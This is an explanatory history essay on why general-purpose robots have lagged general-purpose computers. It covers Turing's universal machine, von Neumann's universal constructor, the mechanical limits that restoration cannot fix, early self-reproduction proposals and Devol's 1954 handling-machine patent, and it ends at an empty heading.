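# Why general-purpose robots have lagged behind general-purpose computers, from the universal constructor of the 1950s to today

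## What makes a computer general-purpose, and what a general-purpose robot would be

A general-purpose computer can do different jobs, such as payroll and chess, by running different programs on the same hardware. Such machines have existed since the late 1940s. A general-purpose robot would be able to do most human manual tasks in places it has not seen before, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each task. Nobody has built one. Existing robots weld car bodies and vacuum floors well, but none can reliably cook dinner, clear up afterwards and fix a dripping tap in an unfamiliar house.

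General-purpose robots have lagged behind general-purpose computers even though the ideas for both came early. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation given the right program, and engineers had one running twelve years later. By the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was working on a universal constructor, a machine that could build any machine possible with a fixed set of parts, given its description. Nobody has yet built a physical version of comparable generality. Since then roboticists have blamed the lag on programming, perception, computing power, hands, data and reliability, usually with some evidence. Judging those explanations requires a clear understanding of the advantages the computer had.

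### Turing's universal machine

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) addresses whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any formula of formal logic, whether it is provable. To answer this, Turing needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. He based his on a clerk calculating a number on paper using only the simplest operations. His machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

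Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 for ever, with an empty square after each digit for rough notes. In the plainer lettering of the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), its table has four rows:

| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
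| d | blank | move right | a |

The machine starts in state a on a blank tape. It prints 0 and moves two squares to the right, passing through state b. It then prints 1, moves two more squares to the right through state d, and returns to state a.

A table like this is text, so it can be written on another machine's tape. Turing devised a code for doing this, in which state number *i* is a D followed by *i* letters A, and blank, 0 and 1 are D, DC and DCC. The first row becomes DADDCRDAA, which means that in state 1 (DA), scanning a blank (D), the machine prints 0 (DC), moves right (R) and enters state 2 (DAA). Replacing each letter, and the semicolon that ends each row, with a digit turns the whole table into one 47-digit number.

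The universal machine has a fixed table of its own. Its tape carries the coded table of some other machine, followed by a record of that machine's current state and scanned symbol. The universal machine searches the coded table for the row that matches the record, prints what that row requires, writes a new record with the new state and position, and then searches again. With the code for the 0101 machine on its tape, it prints 0101. It can do a different machine's work if given that machine's code, without any change to its own table.

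The universal machine can do whatever any machine of this type can do. Turing argued, but did not prove, that this includes everything a person could calculate by following rules, and the claim has held up. Some problems are still beyond the universal machine. In the same paper, Turing proved that no general procedure can tell from a machine's number whether the machine will go on producing digits for ever, and that the question in logic has no mechanical solution either.

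### The stored program

The machine of 1936 was an abstraction with an endless tape, but operators set up early electronic computers such as the British Colossus (1943) and the American ENIAC (1945) with plugs, cables and switches, so a new task meant rearranging the cables. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory as coded symbols, just as it does its data, so changing the task means writing new instructions into memory. The first electronic one to work, the Manchester "Baby", ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Copeland traces the idea directly to the 1936 paper, which von Neumann gave his engineers to read in 1946. Other historians suspect that this account owes a good deal to hindsight.

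Turing explained the practical gain in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing. A machine that calculates in binary must convert decimal numbers to binary and back. A small calculator needs an extra piece of apparatus for this, perhaps bigger than the calculator itself, while the ACE needed two more units of memory to hold the instructions. Turing could handle many such "fussy little details" by "pure paper work", where ordinary engineering would have added special circuits.

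### Why one computer can serve every purpose

A computer can be general-purpose just by manipulating symbols, as a person does on paper, because a symbol means the same thing whatever physical form it takes. A lever with two resting positions can represent 0 and 1, and so can a pair of valves or a pulse on a wire. A program depends only on the pattern of symbols, so it can run on faster or smaller hardware and still give the same answers.

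Errors also do not accumulate. The ACE was to store digits as sound pulses in five-foot tubes of mercury, each holding 1,024 digits, and feed the pulses back in as they emerged, about once a millisecond. Turing pointed out that with a plain amplifier in the loop, both tube and amplifier would have to be extremely good for a signal to survive even ten trips, or a hundredth of a second. The actual circuit used a clock to check whether a pulse was present when one was due, and restored each slightly distorted signal towards a proper 0 or 1, a process Turing called regeneration. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2019), in *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, regards such restoration as the real meaning of "digital", more than the ones and zeroes.

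Restoration even makes it possible to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If a component gives the wrong digit with probability *p* = 0.01, taking the majority of three such components lowers the error rate to 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3 in 10,000, provided they fail independently and the vote itself is sound. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each component were wrong more than half the time, voting would make errors more likely, which is why mathematicians call such results threshold theorems. Gershenfeld credits Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with the first such theorem and von Neumann with applying it to computers.

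Finally, programs cost almost nothing to copy. A computer copies a program by reading its symbols and writing them somewhere else, and because the circuits restore each signal along the way, the millionth copy is as good as the first. Once someone has written a chess program, every compatible computer can run it.

### What changes when the machine handles matter

A robot's control program has all of these advantages, but the rest of the robot does not. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2005), by the MIT engineer Daniel Whitney, gives the fullest account of why. Sponsors at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had urged Whitney's group to "get smart" and design mechanical products the way chip makers design chips. Whitney attributes the difference to power. A mechanical calculator used perhaps 10 watts to move digits, and electronics could replace its gears because only the digits mattered.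 A car engine delivers 100 kilowatts or more, and that power is the product, so a low-power signal can't replace it. Likewise, a robot lifting a pan has to apply physical force to the handle, whether the handle is wet or dry.

Power also makes restoration harder. A typical chip treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as 1, so an error of a tenth of the range disappears at the next step. A jet engine's rotor must be balanced to about 0.01%, or it explodes. Circuits can stop a wrong signal because it carries so little energy. In a machine like the engine, friction, vibration, heat and fatigue arise at power levels comparable to the machine's main work, so designers can only limit them. Wear makes this worse over time, because a loosened joint stays loose until someone repairs it.

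Mechanical parts also change their behaviour when an engineer connects them. A logic gate draws almost no power from the gate before it, so it behaves the same in a circuit of millions as it did on the test bench. A motor, however, slows under load, and a gearbox bends its housing. Whitney estimated that isolating a turbine from its propeller as well as chip designers isolate gates would require a turbine as big as a house driving a propeller no bigger than a computer's cooling fan. Mechanical engineers therefore have to design the parts and the system together, then test the whole system. By Whitney's figures, a microprocessor with 3 million parts took about 300 people three years, while an airliner with the same number of parts may take 5,000 people five years, nearly thirty times the labour.

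Whitney argued from examples, and a jet rotor is an extreme one; a hand closing on a mug can be off by much more than 0.01%. But Whitney also predicted that chips would start to have the kinds of problems mechanical systems have as their power rose, and by 2005 waste heat had become the main barrier to faster processors. That is decent evidence that power, rather than backwardness among mechanical engineers, explains the difference.

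Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, supplies the best counterexample. A child's Lego tower is more accurate than the child's hands, because the bricks align as they click together. Living cells do something similar. A good chemical reaction goes wrong about once in a hundred times, but the ribosome, which assembles proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, makes about one error in 10,000, and DNA copying makes about one in 100 million. So matter can restore itself to a correct state if the parts have the right shape. That is promising for a machine that builds things out of its own special bricks, but it helps much less in a kitchen, where the robot can't choose the shape of the objects.

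The most obvious difference between software and hardware is how easily they can be copied. A new control policy can reach ten thousand robots overnight, but the ten-thousandth arm takes about as much metal as the first, and somebody has to machine, assemble and calibrate it.

### The parts of a robot

The standard definition of a robot, from ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles things or positions them. Its sensors, such as cameras, microphones and touch pads, measure the surroundings and the robot's own posture. An actuator is the motor, piston or artificial muscle that moves a joint. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. A hinge has one, and an arm needs at least six to hold a tool at any point within reach and at any angle. Manipulation covers grasping,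 moving, assembling and otherwise changing objects by contact. The policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. ISO classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot because it does not meet every part of the definition.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

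People call physical machines general-purpose in three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest sense of "general-purpose" is **reprogrammable**, and robots that meet it have been on sale for decades. Industry's official definition of an industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. In IFR's *Industrial robots*, the guide that the International Federation of Robotics uses for its statistics, "reprogrammable" means that the user can change the motions without altering the mechanism. "Multipurpose" means that the user can adapt the robot to a different application with physical alteration, such as replacing the gripper with a welding gun. IEEE's *Industrial robots*, from the engineers' professional society, notes that the definition also leaves out the end effector (the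 gripper or tool at the end of the arm) and the fixtures that hold the workpiece, which are most of what touches the work.

A much stronger sense is **able to make anything**. Von Neumann's universal constructor, the closest physical analogue of Turing's machine, would take a description of an object and build it. Gershenfeld's fab labs, which are workshops of computer-controlled tools, aim at a looser version in which "almost anybody can make almost anything", with people still doing much of the work. This sense concerns the range of products, so a perfect constructor might still be unable to do a chore such as changing the sheets on a bed.

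The remaining sense is **able to do most human tasks**, which is what "general-purpose robot" means from here on. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes such a system as one that takes in an instruction and sensor readings and outputs changes in the world. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) adds the test of whether a robot that has learned to cook a dish in one kitchen can cook it in another. The robot should also be able to take an order such as "clean up the kitchen" and work out that the dishwasher needs emptying first.

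By that standard, the robots of 2026 are partly general-purpose. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Figure AI reports that its robot completed whole tasks 56% of the time in 30 homes new to it. Any run that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure. 1X's home robot, NEO, relies partly on teleoperation, with remote experts supervising the chores it cannot yet do alone.

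People with tools have built every existing machine, so a robot that matched human hands and judgment could, with enough designs, tools and materials, go a long way towards making anything. Being reprogrammable does not by itself give a robot human-level hands and judgment or the ability to make anything.

### Turing's robot in the countryside

Turing considered a human-like machine as early as 1948, in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that Copeland describes as effectively the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Turing suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole person and replace every part with machinery, using cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", along with an electronic brain. The separate parts did not seem far-fetched, since microphones and television cameras could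 already perform some functions of ears and eyes.

Turing expected that a complete mechanical person built with the techniques of the day would be immense, even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have to roam the countryside to learn things for itself, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this approach was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impracticable.

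The report's alternative was a brain with little or no body, able at most to see, speak and hear. Turing proposed games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, and favoured the fields that needed the least contact with the outside world. A chess machine, for example, needs only to tell positions apart on a special board and announce its moves. Turing thought codebreaking would be the most rewarding field and learning languages the most impressive, but that learning languages probably depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Language models trained on text have since proved that guess wrong. Turing's objections to a body were size, slowness and danger. Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning is easier to build into machines than a small child's perception and movement, came forty years later.

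## Von Neumann's universal constructor, 1948 to 1957

In June 1948, the same year that Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery", John von Neumann gave three talks to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about machines that build other machines. He returned to the subject at a symposium in California that September and in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He began a long manuscript in the autumn of 1952, stopped work on it about a year later and died in 1957 without finishing it. Arthur Burks, a philosopher who had worked with von Neumann on early computers, corrected and completed the manuscript and published it with the Illinois lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

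According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann hoped that machines able to reproduce and evolve would become complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. For that he needed a machine that could build any other machine, including one as complex as itself.

### Can a machine build its equal?

Everyday experience gives two opposite answers to whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself, and von Neumann remarked that each seems obvious while one is thinking about it. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. More generally, a machine that builds another seems to need both a complete description of the product and the equipment to follow it, so it should be more complicated than its product, and each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet plants and animals produce offspring as complicated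 as themselves, and over long periods life has produced descendants far more complicated than their ancestors.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, a process that can become "explosive". He admitted that he had no good estimate of the critical size, but guessed that it would be in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

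### One tape, two uses

Von Neumann's design has three working units and a tape. The tape carries a coded description of some machine X, written φ(X), which lists the steps for building it. The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the tape as it goes. The copier, B, turns any tape into two identical tapes. The controller, C, switches on B and then A, attaches the spare tape to the finished X, and releases them together. Like Turing's universal machine, A needs only a new tape to produce something different.

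None of the three units can reproduce itself. The trick is to let X be the whole assembly, A + B + C:

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| B copies the tape | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| A builds a new assembly, using up one tape | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| C joins the new assembly to the remaining tape and releases them | (A + B + C) and, separately, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

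The offspring is now exactly what the parent was at the start. The parent has lost its tape, but Burks says in a note to von Neumann's text that if B makes three copies instead of two, each machine ends up with a tape.

This design avoids an infinite regress. If the tape had to describe the whole offspring, including the offspring's own tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. In von Neumann's later version on a grid, a tape cannot fit inside the machine it describes, because it needs an entry for each of the *N* squares that the machine occupies, plus six numbers for its size and position, plus punctuation. That takes at least 2*N* + 12 squares, so a machine of 100 squares needs a tape of at least 212.

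Von Neumann solved this problem by leaving the tape out of the description. φ(A + B + C) describes only the three working units. A follows the tape as instructions to build those units, while B copies the tape's marks without interpreting them, so a copier of fixed size can handle a tape of any length. The definition also isn't circular, because von Neumann specified A and B without reference to any particular X, and C so that it would work for every X. He was therefore free to choose an X containing all three.

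Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect itself and copy what it found, without using a description. But probing a working machine may set off other parts of it and so change what is being inspected, whereas a tape stays the same while the machine reads it. He suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes as well.

The tape can also describe another machine, D, so that the assembly makes a copy of itself and a D each time. D could be anything that A can build, which is why *From Idea to Reality* traces the idea of a self-reproducing general-purpose factory to this work. If a random change alters the description of D, later generations build the altered version. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

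Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, translating it to make proteins and copying it for the next generation. Von Neumann described the scheme five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

### A lake of floating parts

The symbols don't specify how A builds anything. Von Neumann first imagined a machine floating on a lake, among an unlimited supply of loose parts drifting at random. Burks named this the kinematic model.

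Von Neumann had to decide how complicated the parts should be. Parts as capable as whole organisms would already do what he wanted to explain, while starting from atoms would get him stuck in quantum chemistry. In the June 1948 talks he settled on eight kinds, four for handling signals and four for mechanical work. Three of the signal parts perform the logical operations "*p* or *q*", "*p* and *q*" and "*p* and not *q*", and the fourth produces signals. The mechanical parts are a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to zero length when it receives a signal, a fusing organ that welds two parts together and a cutting organ that separates them.

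When a part drifts against the machine, the machine identifies it using two protruding signal units. A signal part passes a pulse between them, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the machine releases any part not specified on its tape and tests another, until it finds the right one.

To join two girders, the machine places one muscle between their ends and another between the joint and a fusing organ. Both muscles contract, bringing the girder ends and the fusing organ together. The fusing organ welds the girders, and the muscles then relax. Burks reconstructed this process from the notes and memories of people who attended, and he found no sign that von Neumann had worked out how the muscles would attach and detach.

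Even the tape consists of girders, joined in a zigzag. An extra girder sticking out at a corner stands for 1, and a bare corner stands for 0. The machine changes a 1 to a 0 by cutting off the extra girder, but to change a 0 to a 1 it has to catch a girder from the lake, move it into position and weld it on.

Von Neumann never turned this picture into a full design. Burks (1969) explained in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* that a rigorous version would need exact rules for every part and every way the parts could meet. The rules would have to specify, for example, how the machine finds the place for a weld. The fusing organ might have its own sensors, or separate sensors might guide it, but then the machine would have to coordinate the two. Builders of real robots would face the same problem with cameras and grippers.

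Burks thought that writing such rules was not worth the effort. The motion in the model was too unlike real mechanics to teach anyone about mechanics, and it contributed nothing to the understanding of logic and control, so he concluded that the complications it caused "might better be eliminated". He limited this judgement to the study of logical organisation, where he was probably right. But it meant that the best-developed theory of construction left out moving objects around, which matters to anyone who wants a machine that makes physical things.

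### The checkerboard

The version without motion came from a suggestion by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's colleague on the wartime atomic bomb project. Here, space is an endless checkerboard, and each square, or cell, is in one of a fixed number of states. At each tick of a shared clock, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Such a system is now called a cellular automaton. Von Neumann first thought in three dimensions and bought the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find to build models. According to a story that Freitas and Merkle retell, two colleagues then showed him that two dimensions were enough, and he gave the toys to a friend's little boy.

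In von Neumann's grid, every cell has four neighbours (above, below, left and right) and 29 possible states:

| Kind of state | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Empty space, ready to become something else |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in one of four directions; active or resting |
| Special transmission | 8 | Also carries pulses, and can turn ordinary and confluent cells back to blank |
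| Confluent | 4 | Combines signals (logical "and"), splits them and delays them |
| Temporary | 8 | Records the pulses a blank cell has received while it is changing |

A computer in this world is a pattern of transmission and confluent cells. The constructor builds by sending pulses into a blank cell, and the sequence of pulses and gaps determines what the cell becomes. It reaches distant cells with a constructing arm, a path of transmission cells that it extends across blank space by sending pulses along it. In the version that Burks completed, the arm sweeps back and forth over the building site, leaving two rows of finished cells behind it on each pass. The arm then sends a starting pulse into the new machine and withdraws, turning its own cells back to blank.

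Nothing in the grid moves, so a machine has to shift an object by building a copy in the new place and erasing the original. Burks described motion on the grid as a special case of reproduction, and reproduction on the lake as a special case of organised motion.

The machine was too large for any computer of the 1950s to simulate. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny, who wrote up von Neumann's Princeton lectures for *Scientific American*, estimated that it would occupy about 200,000 cells, including its tape. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) presented the first implementation, which Umberto Pesavento, an Italian high-school student, built with the physicist Renato Nobili. They simplified the design by adding three states that let signals cross without interfering. The body took up 6,329 cells and the tape, which held the machine's description, took up 145,315, so Kemeny's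 estimate was about right.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that Pesavento could demonstrate the constructor at work but lacked the computing power for a complete reproduction, which takes about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps a second. Faster methods have since cut the time to minutes. Golly, a free program for exploring cellular automata, comes with a complete self-reproducing machine that uses von Neumann's original 29 states.

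### What von Neumann and Burks proved

The result is an existence proof about the grid. As Burks states it, there is a universal constructor, M_c, that can build and start any finite machine made of resting cells, given a suitable coded description on its tape. M_c is itself a machine of resting cells, so it can build itself. The same grid can also hold a universal Turing machine, and Burks combined the two into a single machine that computes, constructs and reproduces.

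He insisted on the combination because reproduction alone can be trivial. In a grid where each cell is either 0 or 1 and becomes 1 whenever a neighbour is 1, every 1 "reproduces", much as a crystal grows. Later work showed more clearly that a machine can reproduce without being general-purpose. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a small loop that copies itself but cannot build arbitrary machines. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) notes that researchers commonly count the loop as the third generation of self-reproducing systems.

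The constructor's universality also has limits. It can build any pattern of resting cells, but some patterns of active cells are impossible to build. Burks's example is a cell in a temporary state surrounded by confluent cells. Confluent cells can't send building pulses, so nothing could have started work on the middle cell, and the pattern can exist only if someone puts it there at the beginning. This limit matters little in the grid, because a machine can be built at rest and then started with a pulse. But any constructor is universal only for a stated set of parts and a stated way of joining them.

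The proof does not show that such machines would evolve as von Neumann hoped. Hasegawa, at Dublin City University, implemented the architecture in Avida, a software world in which programs compete and mutate. The architecture was unstable and degenerated "surprisingly easily" into plain copying, in which programs no longer used a description.

### What they assumed

In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann said that by taking his parts as given he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. The omitted half was how such parts could be made of real matter.

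The lake holds an unlimited supply of finished parts. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell in a bath of nutrients. The comparison overstates what the machine does, since a cell takes in sugar and makes its own proteins, whereas von Neumann's machine takes in complete muscles and welders. Engineers later used the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a self-replicating system can supply, and the machine on the lake makes none of its parts. The grid provides even more than the lake, because every blank cell already contains the mechanism to become any component, a connection to its neighbours, and a clock that is perfectly synchronised across infinite space.

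Neither model includes energy or force. Von Neumann considered adding a battery as another kind of part but left that for later. A muscle contracts to zero length in one step, whatever it is pulling. The grid has no weight, friction or wear.

Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine on the grid can read its own tape but cannot examine an unfamiliar cell to find its state. It therefore can't diagnose a fault in another machine or reliably repair itself. It also can't reliably clear a site. Ordinary pulses erase only special cells, and special pulses erase only ordinary and confluent ones, so the machine may have to identify what is in the way before removing it. The design assumes that the site is blank. Von Neumann accepted this and warned that if a growing population ran into other active machines, the results would be unforeseeable.

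Von Neumann intended to put some of these things back in later models, but he died before writing any of them. He planned models with more realistic neurons, continuous space and random errors, and expected to add geometry, mechanics, physics and chemistry later, in roughly that order.

### Faulty signals and misplaced parts

Von Neumann did make progress on one kind of failure, errors made by unreliable components. He lectured on reliable computation at Caltech in January 1952, and the text became *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). It extends majority voting to circuits in which every logic gate, including those that count the votes, can give a wrong output. The circuit carries many copies of each signal, and further gates repeatedly correct any copies that disagree with the majority. The method still works if there are enough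 copies, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarize in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*. Voting has to continue throughout the computation because stored information also decays unless the machine actively maintains it, as Gács (1986) stressed in work on the same problem.

Von Neumann was unhappy with his results. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose work on nerve networks had prompted the lectures, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

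The theorem has a more basic limitation for a constructor, because it covers wrong signals in a circuit whose wiring is correct. A faulty gate in this model gives a bad output but stays in place, connected to the right neighbours, and may well give the right output next time. A girder welded in the wrong position is still wrong at the next step, and it may block the part that belongs there. Majority voting can't correct it, even if two other girders are placed correctly. Something has to detect the mistake, cut the girder out and fit another, and each of those actions can go wrong too.

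Suppose a constructor has to place a million parts, in line with von Neumann's guess, and that any misplaced part ruins the product. If it misplaces one part in 10,000, which is about the error rate of the ribosome, the chance of a perfect copy is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or effectively zero. Even at one error in a million, the chance is only 37%. A real design would tolerate some mistakes, but a physical constructor still needs either extraordinary precision or a way to check and repair its work as it goes.

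In 1949 von Neumann calculated that a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, could run for seven hours without a mistake only if the tubes failed less than once in 10¹³ switchings. Real tubes failed more often, so engineers designed computers to stop at the first detected error and wait for a repairman. He said an organism run on that principle would not last a millisecond. Living things carry on despite errors, isolate the damaged region and repair it if they can. Von Neumann thought this must require parts able to watch and reorganise themselves, but he had no design for a machine that did it.

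### From "possible" to "a matter of engineering"

Von Neumann came close to concluding that if a universal constructor is logically possible, building one is only a matter of engineering. In Illinois he said that one could in principle set up a machine shop able to copy any machine, given enough time and raw materials. Designing the constructor would be laborious but "not difficult in principle", because it was a series of steps in formal logic.

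Von Neumann's tape, which the constructor both follows as instructions and copies, refutes the argument that a machine must always be more complex than its products and therefore cannot reproduce itself. That argument was reasonable before 1948, but it fails whatever the machine's parts are made of. Bacteria show better than any proof that self-reproduction is physically possible, since they build copies of themselves out of real matter, find their own energy and repair a good deal of damage. However, a bacterium makes only more bacteria and a limited range of chemicals, and it cannot build something like a bicycle from a description.

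The inference fails as a guide to how hard the engineering will be. Turing's machine only had to read and write symbols, which valves and pulses could do reliably, so a working computer followed within twelve years. A constructor has to find a part, identify it, carry it to the right place and fix it there. The kinematic model treats these as elementary steps, but in a real workshop they are most of the difficulty. On the grid they disappear, because a machine makes a thing by sending signals to the place where it should be. Burks himself wrote that in von Neumann's system "construction and computation are similar activities". That similarity made the proof possible, but it is also why the proof applies so poorly to physical machines.

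Engineers could reasonably try to make the world more like the model, with standard parts that click into the correct position and machines that handle nothing else. Gershenfeld's self-aligning bricks are a step in that direction. But somebody still has to make the bricks, and simpler bricks can require a more complicated design. Pesavento notes that when the computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced the number of states per cell, the constructor became more complicated. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore addressed the missing supply chain by proposing artificial plants that would gather their own raw materials.

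## Practical proposals and the first industrial robots, 1954 to 1980

Freitas and Merkle credit Kemeny's 1955 article, "Man Viewed as a Machine", with bringing von Neumann's constructor to an audience beyond a few specialists. Over the next few years, some scientists tried to work out how a real machine could reproduce. Meanwhile, an American inventor was patenting a machine that could move almost any object around a factory, and only this idea led to a product.

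### Moore's artificial living plants

In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), Moore doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's machine, because it would be useful only as a demonstration. The machine needed a stock room full of finished parts. Moore wanted one that started from air, water and sand and could be harvested by its owners for profit.

The first model would stand on a seashore. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, chlorine, carbon and other elements from the sea, and silicon and perhaps iron and aluminium from the beach. Sunlight would power it through a solar battery or a steam engine. The machine would refine these materials, make them into wires, gears, relays, pipes and tanks, and assemble a copy of itself. If the machines were built mainly of magnesium, people could harvest them for the metal, much as they cut mahogany for timber.

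Moore judged a design by how long a population of the machines would take to double, allowing for those lost to breakdowns and hurricanes. A doubling time of six months or a year would be very successful. If the population doubled every year, one machine would become 2³⁰ machines after 30 years, which is Moore's "more than a billion". If it doubled only about every 14 years, as money does at 5% interest, there would be only four machines after 30 years. Moore called a machine that slow a poor investment. Recent forecasts about robots that build robots still rely on doubling times.

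This test favoured small or very thin machines. A machine twice as long, wide and high contains eight times as much material but catches only four times as much sunlight, so it needs twice as long to collect the energy for a copy. Moore pointed out that algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries.

Moore considered the logic largely solved, thanks to von Neumann. He thought the electrical and mechanical problems were somewhat harder than those of existing automatic factories, but that enough time and money would certainly solve them. Chemistry was the hardest part and might need new discoveries. The machine needed at least a conductor, an insulator and a magnetic material, as well as linings that could withstand molten metal or acid. Each extra material could require another process, whose equipment the machine would also have to reproduce. Moore was therefore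 willing to use inefficient processes if they kept the machine simple.

Moore guessed that the design would take five or ten years and cost as little as $50 million to $75 million if it needed only a short list of easily made materials. Otherwise, it might take decades and hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought this would still be easier than sending people to other planets, but nobody has done either.

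Moore also saw that success would cause problems. The machines would need wheels or propellers so that they didn't block each other's sunlight, and international controls so that they didn't fill the oceans and continents. He thought a gold-making plant would be a bad idea because it would soon make gold nearly worthless, and he preferred fresh water as a product.

In a 1957 lecture, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked how simple a workshop could be if it had to make every one of its own machines and then grow into a complete industrial plant. He hoped that such workshops could build smaller and smaller versions of themselves, down to a microscopic seed. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the lecture did not explain how to control this process, and Zuse did not begin designing prototypes of some components until the late 1960s.

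### Wooden blocks and model trains

Two scientists did build physical systems that reproduced, but they did it by giving the parts most of the necessary abilities in advance.

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described two kinds of wooden block, A and B, with hooks that could join them as either A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks from side to side in a channel too low for them to climb over each other, they collided but never joined. But if he first added a linked A-B pair, the blocks that bumped into it turned to the angle needed to hook together and formed more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. Inspired by the way DNA copies itself, Penrose later made more complicated blocks that could copy longer chains.

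Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway. Two types of car circulated on an oval track with several sidings. The A cars carried instructions, and the B cars could detect passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson started with an A car and a B car joined on one siding. When a loose A car passed, the pair diverted it onto the next siding. The pair then did the same with a B car, which made a second pair.

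Both systems worked, but they could make only more pairs or chains of the same parts. Penrose's blocks came already cut, and the "offspring" was two of them hooked together. The *Montreal Gazette* still called the implications of his work "tremendous—and a little terrifying". Jacobson's A cars already contained their instructions, so his trains skipped the copying step central to von Neumann's design. Jacobson described the models as simple assemblies of complex parts, and living things as the reverse. He sketched versions that would copy the instructions, lay their own sidings and recycle dead trains, but built none of them.

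### Devol's patent

The inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable handling machine on 10 December 1954. In *Programmed article transfer*, he wrote that factories had only two ways of controlling machines that moved things. One was a cam, a shaped piece of metal whose outline pushes the mechanism through a fixed motion. Each motion required its own cam, so cams made sense only for large volumes of the same task. The other way was to use a human operator, who could adapt immediately to a new job but had to be paid. Looms and machine tools had used programs for years, but nobody had applied flexible programming to the routine job of moving articles.

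Devol described his invention as "a more or less general purpose machine" that would suit a huge variety of jobs "where cyclic control is to be desired". He suggested the name "Universal automation, or Unimation", and compared its value in the factory to that of business machines in the office. The condition of cyclic control narrowed the claim considerably, to jobs that repeat the same motions.

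The machine had a gripper on a powered arm. A row of thin iron strips ran along each direction of travel, and each strip was notched with a binary code that marked its position. A sensor moving with the arm read the code at its current position. A magnetic drum stored the codes of the positions the arm had to visit. The arm kept moving until the sensor's code matched the one on the drum, and the drum then advanced to the next instruction. Because a fast arm might overshoot, another device detected the approaching match and slowed the arm.

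An operator programmed the machine by taking it through the job once. To unload cartons from a pallet onto a conveyor, the operator would:

1. move the gripper above the conveyor and record that position on the drum;
2. move it above the first carton and record again;
3. lower it, record the position, and record the command to grip;
4. lift the carton, carry it across, lower it and release it, recording each step;
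5. do the same for every other carton.

The machine could then replay the whole sequence. A pallet of nine cartons needed nine sets of movements, because the drum stored only positions, not a description of a carton. If a carton was a foot too far to the left, the gripper would miss it. Devol's cartons therefore stood in a "regular patterned arrangement". In one version the gripper also read a magnetic label to check that the item it held was the right one, but it could not search for a misplaced item.

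### The Unimate goes to work

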